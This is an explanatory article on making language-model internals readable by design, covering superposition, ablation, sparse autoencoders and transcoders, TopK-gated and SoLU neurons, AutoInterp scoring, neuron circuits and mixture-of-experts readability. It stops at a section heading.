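# Sparse activations, localized state and recoverable graphs as built-in interpretability in language models

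## What there is to read inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a text, split into word fragments called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Anyone with a copy of the model can print every number inside it. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers stand for and how they produce the output. Most of this research fits a second tool to a finished model to interpret it. A smaller line of work changes the model itself to make its parts easier to read. Two examples are the Dragon Hatchling (BDH), an architecture whose memory has one entry for each pair of neurons, and weight-sparse transformers, in which most connections are exactly zero.

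### One token's path

Take the word "French" in a prompt, and suppose it is a single token. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first looks up a vector for it, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things, as *TokenGate* (2026) sets out. An attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens. A second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token by itself. Both add their results to the running vector, so that after layer ℓ

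h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by another matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formulas.

The neurons sit in the MLP. In the simplest version, neuron i has a list of input weights k_i and a list of output weights v_i. The model multiplies the incoming vector x by the input weights, adds up the products, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative (ReLU). The result is the neuron's activation a_i. The MLP outputs the sum a_1·v_1 + a_2·v_2 + …, so a neuron at zero adds nothing for that token and a neuron at 3 adds three times its output weights. Many recent models instead use gated neurons, whose activation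 is the product of two such terms and can also be strongly negative. For this reason, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) counts each gated neuron as two units, one per sign.

An inspector can therefore read three kinds of numbers. Weights are the lists k_i and v_i and the matrices of the attention step. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every text. Activations are computed anew for each token at each layer. State is whatever the model carries from earlier tokens to later ones.

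In an ordinary transformer, the state is the key-value cache, or KV cache. For each token, every attention layer computes and stores a key vector and a value vector. When a later token produces a query vector, the layer compares it with the stored keys and adds in the corresponding values in proportion to the match, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains. The keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream, and *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) therefore argues that the cache holds no information beyond the residual stream and only saves recomputation.

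Several model families of 2026 replace most of their attention layers with layers that keep a recurrent memory, a matrix S of fixed size. In the simplest form the update for token t is

S_t = α_t·S_(t−1) + k_t·v_tᵀ,

which fades the old matrix by a factor α_t between 0 and 1 and adds the product of the new key and value. Qwen3.5, an open-weight family from Alibaba, uses a variant that also overwrites what the matrix already held under that key. Shin (2026), in *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*, gives the sizes for the 4-billion-parameter version, which has 8 attention layers and 24 recurrent ones. Its cache grows by 16,384 numbers with every token, while its recurrent state stays at about 12.6 million numbers, so the two are equal at 768 tokens. A cached entry never changes after the model writes it. The recurrent matrix changes at every token.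 For someone trying to read the memory this matters a good deal: the cache has an address for each position in the text, whereas the matrix, as *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) puts it, summarizes previous updates, and a single entry can mix contributions from the whole text so far.

The two memories also do different jobs. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had two hybrid models process a context, deleted one of the memories, and then asked a question. With the cache alone, the models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at looking up listed items, while with the recurrent state alone they scored zero. When the models were instructed to answer in a particular language, the recurrent state alone preserved 70–80% of normal performance and the cache alone about 1%. Some of these losses could come from the deletion itself,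 because the models had never run without one of their memories in training. The researchers therefore also combined the intact cache from one context with the intact recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer took its fact from the first context and its language from the second.

State is localized when each of its entries belongs to an identifiable neuron or pair of neurons. Neither memory meets this definition. A cache entry belongs to an identifiable token, but the coordinates of its key and value are not neurons.

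### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Activations would be fairly easy to read if every neuron were instead monosemantic, responding to only one human-recognizable concept. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in its activations.

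Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colors. Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts to store. It can give each concept a direction in the plane, as far apart as possible:

red = (1, 0), green = (−0.5, 0.87), blue = (−0.5, −0.87).

The network stores a mixture by adding the colors' directions in proportion to their amounts. The first neuron changes with all three colors and the second with two of them, so neither neuron stands for a single color. Some information is also lost. A dark red with amounts (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with amounts (1, ⅔, ⅔) both land on the point (⅓, 0), so they can't be distinguished downstream. But if at most two of the colors are present at once, each point in the plane corresponds to only one mixture.

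A network can recover the concepts by multiplying the stored vector with each direction and applying ReLU:

| Concepts present | Stored vector | Match with red, green, blue | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single concept is recovered perfectly. Two are correctly identified but at half strength, and three cancel out. The loss depends on how often concepts occur together. If each color is present independently half the time, all three occur together in one input in eight, compared with one in a million if each is present 1% of the time. In larger collections, some overlaps are positive, which gives an absent concept a small positive match. Subtracting a small constant before the ReLU removes this match, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that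 networks trained on such problems learn a small negative constant.

The idea in its current form comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an experiment with small networks that had to pass five features of varying importance through two dimensions. Making the features rarer led the networks to store more features than they had dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from this that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

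In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) give evidence of superposition from a model trained on text. They trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of a layer with 8,192 neurons, of which only eight are active on any token. Each neuron in the smaller layer drew 80% of its association from roughly 150 of the original neurons. One neuron in the smaller layer combined body-part words, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time. The experiment produced superposition deliberately, by compression, so it does not establish that ordinary training produces it the same way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, leaves open whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful.

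### Ablation

Observing when a neuron is active shows only a correlation. To find out whether the model uses the neuron, researchers change its activation. In ablation, they replace the activation with zero or an average and measure how the output changes.

The choice of replacement affects the result. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 5 and is 5.5 on the current token. Setting it to zero removes all 5.5, while setting it to the average removes only the 0.5 specific to this token. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and not necessarily neutral for the model, so zero ablation can break things that have little to do with the neuron's role. Replacing with averages can also mislead. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), average-ablating either of two quite different groups of attention heads (the parallel lookups within an attention layer) lowered a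 score from about 60 to about 50, so the test barely distinguished them. The replacement can instead come from another real input. If activations from "the capital of Italy is" go into a run on "the capital of France is" and the answer changes from Paris to Rome, those activations carried the difference between the two prompts.

A small effect is also hard to interpret. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that knocking out one attention layer in Chinchilla, a 7-billion-parameter model, increased another layer's effect, which partly compensated for the loss. This looks like self-repair, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes that description for at least one well-studied task. It argues that the compensating heads already counteract the others in the undamaged model, and that removing one side reveals this opposition. On either account, a neuron whose removal changes little may still contribute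 to the intact model's computation.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a model's neurons mix concepts, researchers can try to separate those concepts after the model is trained. Tools for doing this belong to post-hoc interpretability.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained to reproduce an activation vector x from a few active units. It computes z = f(W_enc·x + b_enc), where f sets most entries to zero, and then the reconstruction x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activity. The list z is much longer than x, often about 32 times, and its entries, called features, are each hoped to pick out one concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. Four types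 of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. On real model activations, SAEs with some parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behavior. SAEs may still find real structure, but these scores cannot show that they do.

A transcoder is built much like an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it approximates a computation rather than reproducing a representation. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) introduced the method for tracing circuits, the subsets of units and connections said to carry out one behavior. Transcoders did better than SAEs in the Sparse Transformer, where the true output weights of every neuron are available for comparison. Their features matched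 those weights with an average cosine similarity of 0.709, against 0.465 for an SAE (1 would be a perfect match). But 0.709 is still an angle of about 45 degrees, in a test where an exact match was possible. A transcoder can also predict the right outputs through a different computation from the model's, a concern that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes to the researcher Chris Olah. One check compares how the transcoder's and the layer's outputs change when the input changes slightly. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for a layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B and found an agreement of about 0.3, nearly all of it from transcoder features that were near-copies of single neurons in the original layer. The remaining features reached about 0.05 and mostly failed to reappear when training started from a different random seed. They do capture some things that single neurons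 miss, such as specific two-word phrases, but it is unclear whether the model itself uses these features.

### Built-in interpretability and its degrees

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem to standard training, which optimizes only prediction. This training creates no set of explanatory variables tied to the prediction, so a post-hoc method may find a correct explanation but is not guaranteed to. Interpretability is built in when the units people inspect are the ones the model runs on, which avoids the translation step. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), puts this in causal terms, requiring the readable components to lie on the computation path so that modifying them directly changes the output.

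An SAE that runs beside a model fails this test because the model runs the same without it. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them would pass, but the result is a different and usually worse model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that when researchers did this to GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE, prediction quality fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

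Every neuron in an ordinary transformer also passes this test, including the polysemantic ones. So being native is necessary but far from sufficient. The units must also be legible, and both their legibility and the share of the computation that goes through them are matters of degree. Gao and colleagues describe models that can use only a list of named concepts to make predictions, and hybrids that add an unlabeled side channel to recover lost performance. They count the hybrids as built-in designs with partial fidelity. In a hybrid, the labeled concepts can be perfectly clear while part of the answer comes through the side channel.

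A readable unit does not explain a behavior either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* divides the work into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. Built-in designs help mainly with the first step. In the experiment with the two memories, models with only the cache could correctly name French as the requested language but kept answering in English. Someone who found "French" in the cache would have read it accurately but wrongly predicted that the model would answer in French.

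### Three kinds of sparsity

Most designs that build interpretability into language models rely on sparsity, which can mean three different things. An example MLP might have 1,000 neurons with 100 input weights each.

With sparse activations, all 100,000 input weights may be non-zero, but only, say, 20 neurons are active on any one token, and a different 20 on the next. The Sparse Transformer enforces this by keeping the few largest activations and setting the rest to zero. Gated neurons, common in current models, reduce activity but do not guarantee zeros.

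With sparse weights, each neuron might keep 5 of its 100 inputs. The other 95 connections are missing for every text, which makes the wiring easier to trace, but all 1,000 neurons could still be active at once.

Mixture-of-experts routing divides the neurons into blocks, and a small router picks which blocks to use for each token. If it picks two out of ten blocks of 100, the other 800 neurons are inactive. The model is sparse in a sense, but all 200 neurons in the chosen blocks can be active and densely connected. Developers adopted routing mainly to save computation, and Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina note that the units it activates remain polysemantic. Routing may help legibility indirectly, by allowing a model to have many more neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for single neurons whose strongest response was to a given two-word phrase. They found one for 20.1% of phrases in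 a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, and for close to none in dense models.

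## Sparse activations and neurons with one meaning

A model that can use only a handful of neurons per token has little room for superposition. If only eight neurons are active, there are not fifty others to indicate which of several meanings each one has. Researchers therefore expected sparse activations to push neurons toward a single meaning. There is fairly good evidence that sparsity makes single neurons easier to label, but much weaker evidence that the label covers everything the neuron does.

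### Thresholds and penalties

ReLU is the simplest source of zeros. With random weights, it sets a neuron's output to zero about half the time, and training raises that share. *BitSparse* (2026), a paper on storing activations compactly, measured the share during training in a 162-million-parameter transformer that uses squared ReLU, which outputs zero for the same inputs as ReLU. About 50% of the model's activations were zero at the start, and the share soon reached 82%. In the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H, the average was 92.7%, and every batch of text had at least 91.7% zeros.

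A penalty on activity makes activations sparser still. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, added a small multiple of the average absolute activation to the training loss, so that a neuron stays active only where it reduces the prediction loss by more than the penalty it adds. More than 99% of activations were then zero, with a negligible effect on benchmark scores. Their aim was speed, and both running and training became up to about 20% faster.

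Neither method fixes how many neurons are active on a given token. Cetin and colleagues found that the tokens with the most active neurons often had orders of magnitude more than the average token. A low average doesn't help someone inspect a token where hundreds of neurons are active.

### SoLU and the features it may hide

In 2022 researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to make neurons compete. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with

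SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

where softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers taking nearly everything. Large activations suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A concept that sits on one neuron passes almost unchanged, as (4, 0, 0, 0) does. A concept spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Spreading therefore becomes expensive, although few activations are exactly zero.

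On its own, SoLU hurt performance about as much as making the model 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, which rescales the whole vector to a standard size, restored the lost performance. The researchers then showed human evaluators (including some of the paper's authors) the passages that activated a neuron most strongly, without revealing which model it came from. The evaluators had a minute or two to find one rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They succeeded for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones in models of up to 40 layers. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the figures were 42% and 33%.

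The LayerNorm complicates this result because it rescales whatever it receives. If no neuron is strongly active, a spread-out pattern that SoLU has shrunk returns to full size. Elhage and colleagues suspected that superposed features were getting through in this way. One of them sorted around a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to have nothing to do with either word. The check was informal and unblinded, but its result fits the suspicion. If they are right, SoLU makes some features easier to read but hides others, and someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had seen all of them.

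The researchers later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure because the strongest examples show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it is strongly active. They no longer considered this a good guide for designing monosemantic models. Most newer measures share the problem to some degree.

### The TopK gate

A TopK gate keeps the K largest activations and sets all others to exactly zero. Suppose five neurons receive weighted inputs of 3, −1, 0.5, 2 and 1.9. ReLU turns these into 3, 0, 0.5, 2 and 1.9, and a gate with K = 2 leaves 3, 0, 0, 2 and 0. A later step cannot enlarge the suppressed activations, as it can with SoLU, because they are exactly zero. But the gate also zeroes the fifth neuron, which matched its pattern almost as well as the fourth. A zero can therefore mean either that the neuron's concept is absent or that other neurons had larger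 activations.

The Sparse Transformer of October 2026 puts this gate in every MLP:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x)).

Each row of V_in holds one neuron's input weights, and each column of V_out its output weights. The model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, 32 times the width of the residual stream, and eight of them are active on any token, so each MLP output is a sum of at most eight known vectors. Korznikov and colleagues trained the model on about 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4.

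With a strict gate, a neuron that never ranks among the top eight receives no training signal and can stay inactive permanently. The researchers therefore checked every 1,000 steps and reset any neuron that was active on fewer than five tokens in a million. In the end, 3.5% of the neurons in this model were dead, compared with 22.9% at double the width, so they did not choose the wider version.

### How AutoInterp scores a neuron

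To measure readability, Korznikov and colleagues used a score called AutoInterp on 100 randomly chosen neurons per model. For each neuron, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes a short description based on the passages that activate it most. GPT-4o-mini then receives 20 new passages, ten on which the neuron is active and ten on which it is inactive, and uses only the description to classify them. The score is the share it classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

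| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | AutoInterp | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | none | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | none | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | none | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The description of a typical Sparse Transformer neuron sorts about 17 of 20 passages correctly, compared with 12 for a dense model that predicts text equally well. Width explains only a small part of the gap, since the equally wide dense model scores 0.667, or about 13 of 20. The dense models also use ReLU, so many of their activations are probably already zero, but they have no hard limit on how many can be nonzero. All the models share a single random seed, so the intervals reflect variation from sampling neurons but not from retraining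 the models.

### What a label leaves out

The researchers drew the ten active passages in proportion to activation strength, so strong activations are overrepresented. Suppose a neuron is active at strength 1.0 on loud noises and, equally often, at strength 0.1 on unrelated words. About nine of the ten active passages will come from the loud noises. A description that mentions only loud noises will sort those nine and the ten silent passages correctly and score about 0.95, even though it misses half of the occasions on which the neuron is active.

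The paper's examples, which show 20 randomly chosen neurons at several levels of activity, suggest that this matters for some neurons and not for others. One neuron in the last layer responds to "made sure", as in "From that day on, Timmy made sure to always ask", and still responds to the same phrase at a tenth of its peak activity. A neuron in the fourth layer is labeled as responding to the colon or dash before a surprise is revealed, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". At a tenth of its peak, it is active in "It was foolish to throw the telephone away" and "One day she heard that". The label describes this neuron's strongest activity quite well, but its weak activity, which also adds to the model's output, seems to be about something broader.

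AutoInterp has two other limitations. A description can list two unrelated concepts and still sort the passages well, so a high score does not prove that a neuron has one meaning. AutoInterp also tests only whether the description identifies when the neuron is active. The neuron's effect on the prediction depends on its output weights and the later layers, so the researchers used ablation to study it.

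### An 11-neuron circuit for "eat"

Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the Sparse Transformer assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. To find the neurons responsible, Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by how much zeroing each one changed this probability. They then built up a circuit with beam search, which extends several promising candidate sets by one neuron at a time. Two ratios measure the result:

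F = P(circuit alone) / P(full model)

C = P(circuit removed) / P(full model)

For the faithfulness ratio F, they set every MLP neuron outside the circuit to zero and check how much of the probability survives. For the completeness ratio C, they zero the circuit itself and leave the rest running. A perfect circuit has F = 1 and C = 0. (The name is a little confusing, since a lower C means a more complete circuit.)

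Eleven neurons gave F = 0.95 and C = 0.2. With only those eleven, the probability of "eat" was still about 0.94. Without them, it fell to about 0.19. The neurons form three groups:

- Neurons in the first layer respond to the words "for", "something" and "to".
- Neurons in the first two layers respond to a hungry character and to a character's name.
- Neurons in the last three layers raise the probability of verbs, and of "eat" in particular.

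Together, the neurons represent a named character who is hungry and looking for something to do, so the next word is a verb for eating. Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat", "eating" and "ate" less likely, as expected from this interpretation.

The 11 neurons are a tiny fraction of the model's 40,960 mostly because the gate leaves so few active. With at most 40 active neurons per word, the ten-word prompt has at most about 400 activations to choose from. This sparsity also weakens one of the paper's controls. Zeroing 11 random neurons left the probability almost unchanged (C of about 0.998), but if those neurons came from the whole model, nearly all of them were probably already at zero. A harder test would zero 11 other active neurons.

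The circuit also contains only MLP neurons. The word "hungry" appears seven words before the end of the prompt, so attention has to carry it forward. The attention heads keep running in both tests, so F and C don't measure that step.

Of 15 further prompts, 14 reached an F of at least 0.95 within 50 neurons, and the median circuit had 12. All the prompts resemble the training stories, and for each the model gave its answer a probability of at least 0.8, so these are easy predictions. The following five, which include "eat", show how differently the two ratios can behave:

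| Predicted word | Neurons needed for F ≥ 0.95 | F | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 0.956 | 0.198 |
| cry | 15 | 0.989 | 0.009 |
| table | 19 | 0.961 | 0.008 |
| door | 49 | 0.952 | 0.016 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.961 | 0.905 |

For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to produce "mirror". Yet removing them leaves 90% of the probability in place, and even a 20-neuron circuit only lowers C to 0.625. Judged by F alone, this would look like the best circuit in the table, but it evidently describes only one of several mechanisms that can produce the word. F can also exceed 1, as it did for "chase" with 20 neurons (1.11), because some of the deleted neurons were lowering the answer's probability.

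### The price in width

Restricting a model to eight active neurons makes its predictions worse, and extra width can make up for it. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) had already proposed layers that are both wide and sparsely activated as a design for readable models. Korznikov and colleagues measured the exchange rate by training 35 models with different widths and limits. They fitted the loss, the average prediction error, with

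L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015),

where M is the number of MLP neurons divided by the width of the residual stream.

Cutting the number of active neurons K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.032. To cancel this 3.2% increase, the width M has to grow by a factor r with r^0.038 = 1.032, which gives r = 8^(0.015/0.038), or about 2.3. Taking the ends of the exponents' 95% intervals gives values of r from about 1.9 to 3.

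The formula's error is also large relative to the effect it describes. For the main model (M = 32, K = 8), the formula gives a loss of 1.44, but the actual loss was 1.466. That error is more than half the predicted increase in loss from reducing K from 64 to 8 at this width, which is about 0.04. The figure of 2.3 also covers only the tightening of an existing gate. The dense model with the same loss as the Sparse Transformer has M = 4, so the model with a gate of eight needed eight times the width of the one with no gate.

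Whether these exponents hold for large models is an open question, largely because of the training text. TinyStories covers a small world of characters, toys, parks and lessons learned, and the model's roughly 41,000 neurons may be enough to give most of the important concepts a neuron each. A model trained on the web has to represent people, places, programming languages and scientific fields. Most of these are rare, and superposition stores rare concepts with the least interference. The paper acknowledges that its model cannot represent abstract reasoning, world knowledge or long-range dependencies. SoLU's advantage also declined at 50 billion parameters, which is another reason not to extrapolate, although the evaluators may have needed more than two minutes to interpret the more sophisticated neurons of a larger model.

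### TopK in the residual stream

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied the gate to web text and to models of up to about a billion parameters, but placed it on the vector that each layer passes to the next. Only 64 of the vector's 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates stay non-zero. Unlike the neurons discussed so far, each coordinate runs through the whole model, so an inspector can follow it from layer to layer. Early in training, for example, coordinate 894 responded to the word "work" only in the lower layers, and later it did so in nearly all of them.

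Two adjustments made training work. The researchers introduced the gate gradually, fading out the activations it would remove over the first 20% of training. They also left the last two layers without a gate. In a small eight-layer model, gating every layer gave a perplexity of 19.4, and freeing the last two brought it down to 16.1, compared with 14.7 for an ordinary model. (A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 15 tokens.)

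The cost was considerable. These are the results for the largest pair of models, with 24 layers and 2,048 coordinates, each trained on 20 billion tokens:

| Measure | Ordinary | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 64.1% | 32.6% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 37.5% | 27.9% |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 38.8% | 35.1% |
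| Winogrande, resolving pronouns | 53.2% | 52.3% |

The paper describes these accuracies as competitive and the differences as a few points. That is fair for LAMBADA and Winogrande but not for ARC-Easy, where the score halves to not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The 24-layer TopK model has slightly worse perplexity than an ordinary eight-layer model of the same width (11.22). Extra width helps somewhat. An eight-layer TopK model with 2,048 coordinates had lower perplexity than an ordinary one with 1,024, but still scored 16 points lower on ARC-Easy.

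In return, the coordinates became more specialized. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each coordinate's average activation spreads over the vocabulary. Entropy is low when a few tokens account for most of the activation. It was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the early layers of the ordinary model and 6 to 7 in all the gated layers, and it rose again in the two layers without a gate. If the logarithms are natural, an entropy of 6 to 7 corresponds to an even spread over roughly 400 to 1,100 tokens, compared with more than 10,000 in the ordinary model's early layers. This is a large change, but still some way from one word per coordinate.

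The tokens that activate a coordinate also became more similar in meaning, according to a second measure that fell from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7. This measure includes only tokens whose average activation exceeds a high threshold, so it too describes strong activity. The researchers labeled a few of the most selective coordinates by hand, with labels such as "work" and "history", and amplifying some of these coordinates shifted the generated text toward the labeled topic. They did not check labels across a random sample, so there is no equivalent of the 0.866 for these models.

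### Evidence from larger models

Researchers have tested related ideas in larger models more than they have tested the TopK gate itself. The 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times the compute. Its readability comes from a module trained on more than 33,000 labeled concepts, so its success is little evidence of whether sparse neurons acquire single meanings on their own.

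Mixture-of-experts models come closer to having one meaning per neuron, because their routers leave most neurons unused on each token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared them with dense models, testing 12 models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of code. For each concept they trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on only a few neurons. If a probe needs only one neuron, the concept is not spread across many. In the mixture-of-experts models, probes using one neuron often worked nearly as well as probes using 64, while one-neuron probes did much worse in the dense models. The gap was wider for models that use a smaller share of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%, had neurons that were closer to having one meaning than those of Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%.

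This is the best evidence that the effect of sparsity extends to models people actually use, but the test favored a positive result. Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer and the best expert for each concept, and they tested each expert only on tokens the router sent to it. A mixture-of-experts model also has many more neurons to search. A more basic limit is that the experiment starts from a concept and looks for a neuron. A neuron that reliably detects LaTeX could also detect other things, and the experiment doesn't show what the millions of other neurons do.

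In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained 19-layer models on 10 billion tokens of science and code. In their design, each layer has 768 very small experts, and a router picks 38 of them for each token. Every expert reads the whole residual stream but writes to only one coordinate, which no other expert in that layer can write to. In a standard mixture of experts, each expert writes to all the coordinates, so their contributions mix.

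A language model described each output coordinate from the 20 passages that activated it most, then rated from 0 to 10 how well the description fitted the next 20. The researchers rescaled the average rating to a fraction r. They repeated the rating with a description borrowed from another coordinate in the same layer, which gave a fraction q, and computed

specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q).

| Model | Fit of own description (r) | Fit of borrowed description (q) | Specificity |
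|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |

The standard mixture of experts has the best score in the first column, but its descriptions are so broad that they fit other coordinates almost as well. Its specificity was about the same (0.289) after a random rotation scrambled the coordinates, so the original coordinates had no special meaning. Sparse routing alone was therefore not enough to make the output readable. This does not contradict Herbst and colleagues, who examined the neurons inside the experts rather than the coordinates the experts write to. The private coordinates did about as well as a sparse autoencoder fitted to the dense model's output, which scored 0.489.

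The new design predicted text slightly better than the dense model at about the same compute, with a loss of 2.417 against 2.452. The standard mixture of experts reached 2.22 with 3% more compute and a third more parameters, so a developer who already uses one would lose some prediction quality by switching to the new design for its readable coordinates. The readability result comes from one trained model of each kind, and the descriptions are again based only on the strongest activations.

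Mankash and colleagues also tested whether labeled coordinates contribute to a prediction. After "A right angle is 90", their model predicts "degrees" with a probability of 0.715. They picked four active coordinates with labels such as "measurement numbers" and set them to zero. The score for "degrees", before conversion to a probability, fell by 1.79. When they instead zeroed other active coordinates from the same layers, it fell by less than 0.15 in 95% of 1,000 comparisons. The labeled coordinates clearly passed this harder control, which the "eat" circuit lacked. But the probability of "degrees" only dropped to 0.670, so the model could still reach its answer without them.

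## Readable neurons in ordinary dense models

The Sparse Transformer needs eight times the width of an ordinary model to predict text equally well. The extra width is worthwhile only if ordinary neurons are hard to read, as most researchers have long believed. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because so many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still describes neurons in much the same way. Several other studies from 2026 weaken this view by showing fairly convincingly that many neurons in ordinary models have an identifiable main role. They don't show that a handful of neurons accounts for each prediction, and they provide little evidence about attention or memory.

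### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a model needs for a single behavior. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B, a dense transformer from Meta with about 459,000 neurons. They gave it pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which should be followed by "are" and "is". Harder pairs put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They sought to explain m, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

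Ablating 459,000 neurons one at a time would be slow. The researchers instead used a method called RelP, which estimates every neuron's effect from a single backward pass through the model:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the altered text) × gradient of m.

The gradient is the change in m per unit of change in the neuron's activation. If a neuron outputs 2 for "The parents" and 0.5 for "The parent", and the gradient is 0.4, its score is (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6.

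An ordinary gradient is reliable only for tiny changes, because the model is nonlinear. RelP therefore computes the gradient through a simplified copy of the model that keeps some quantities fixed at their values for the current text. These include the attention pattern (how strongly each head draws on each earlier token) and the scale factor in each normalization step. Where the model multiplies two terms, as in a gated neuron, each term would get credit for the whole product, so RelP halves the gradient there.

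The researchers kept the highest-scoring neurons, replaced all other activations with their averages, and measured m on new sentences in the real model. About 200 neurons preserved almost all of the preference for the correct verb, and removing them eliminated almost all of it. The paper's abstract gives the number only as on the order of 100. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same faithfulness. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

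Earlier comparisons had favored autoencoders partly because they wrongly treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. Each coordinate is a sum over all the neurons in the layer. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error. An autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly, so its circuits may need an unlabeled "error" node to make up the difference.

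A small circuit can still be hard to read. Each of the 200 neurons might also take part in dozens of other behaviors, which this experiment could not detect. The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. When Arora and colleagues pruned the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", their method returned 257 neurons, and they hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. Even among these 23, one neuron grouped under "say Austin" was automatically described as "words ending in 'un'". They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

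### Cammarata's estimate of 90%

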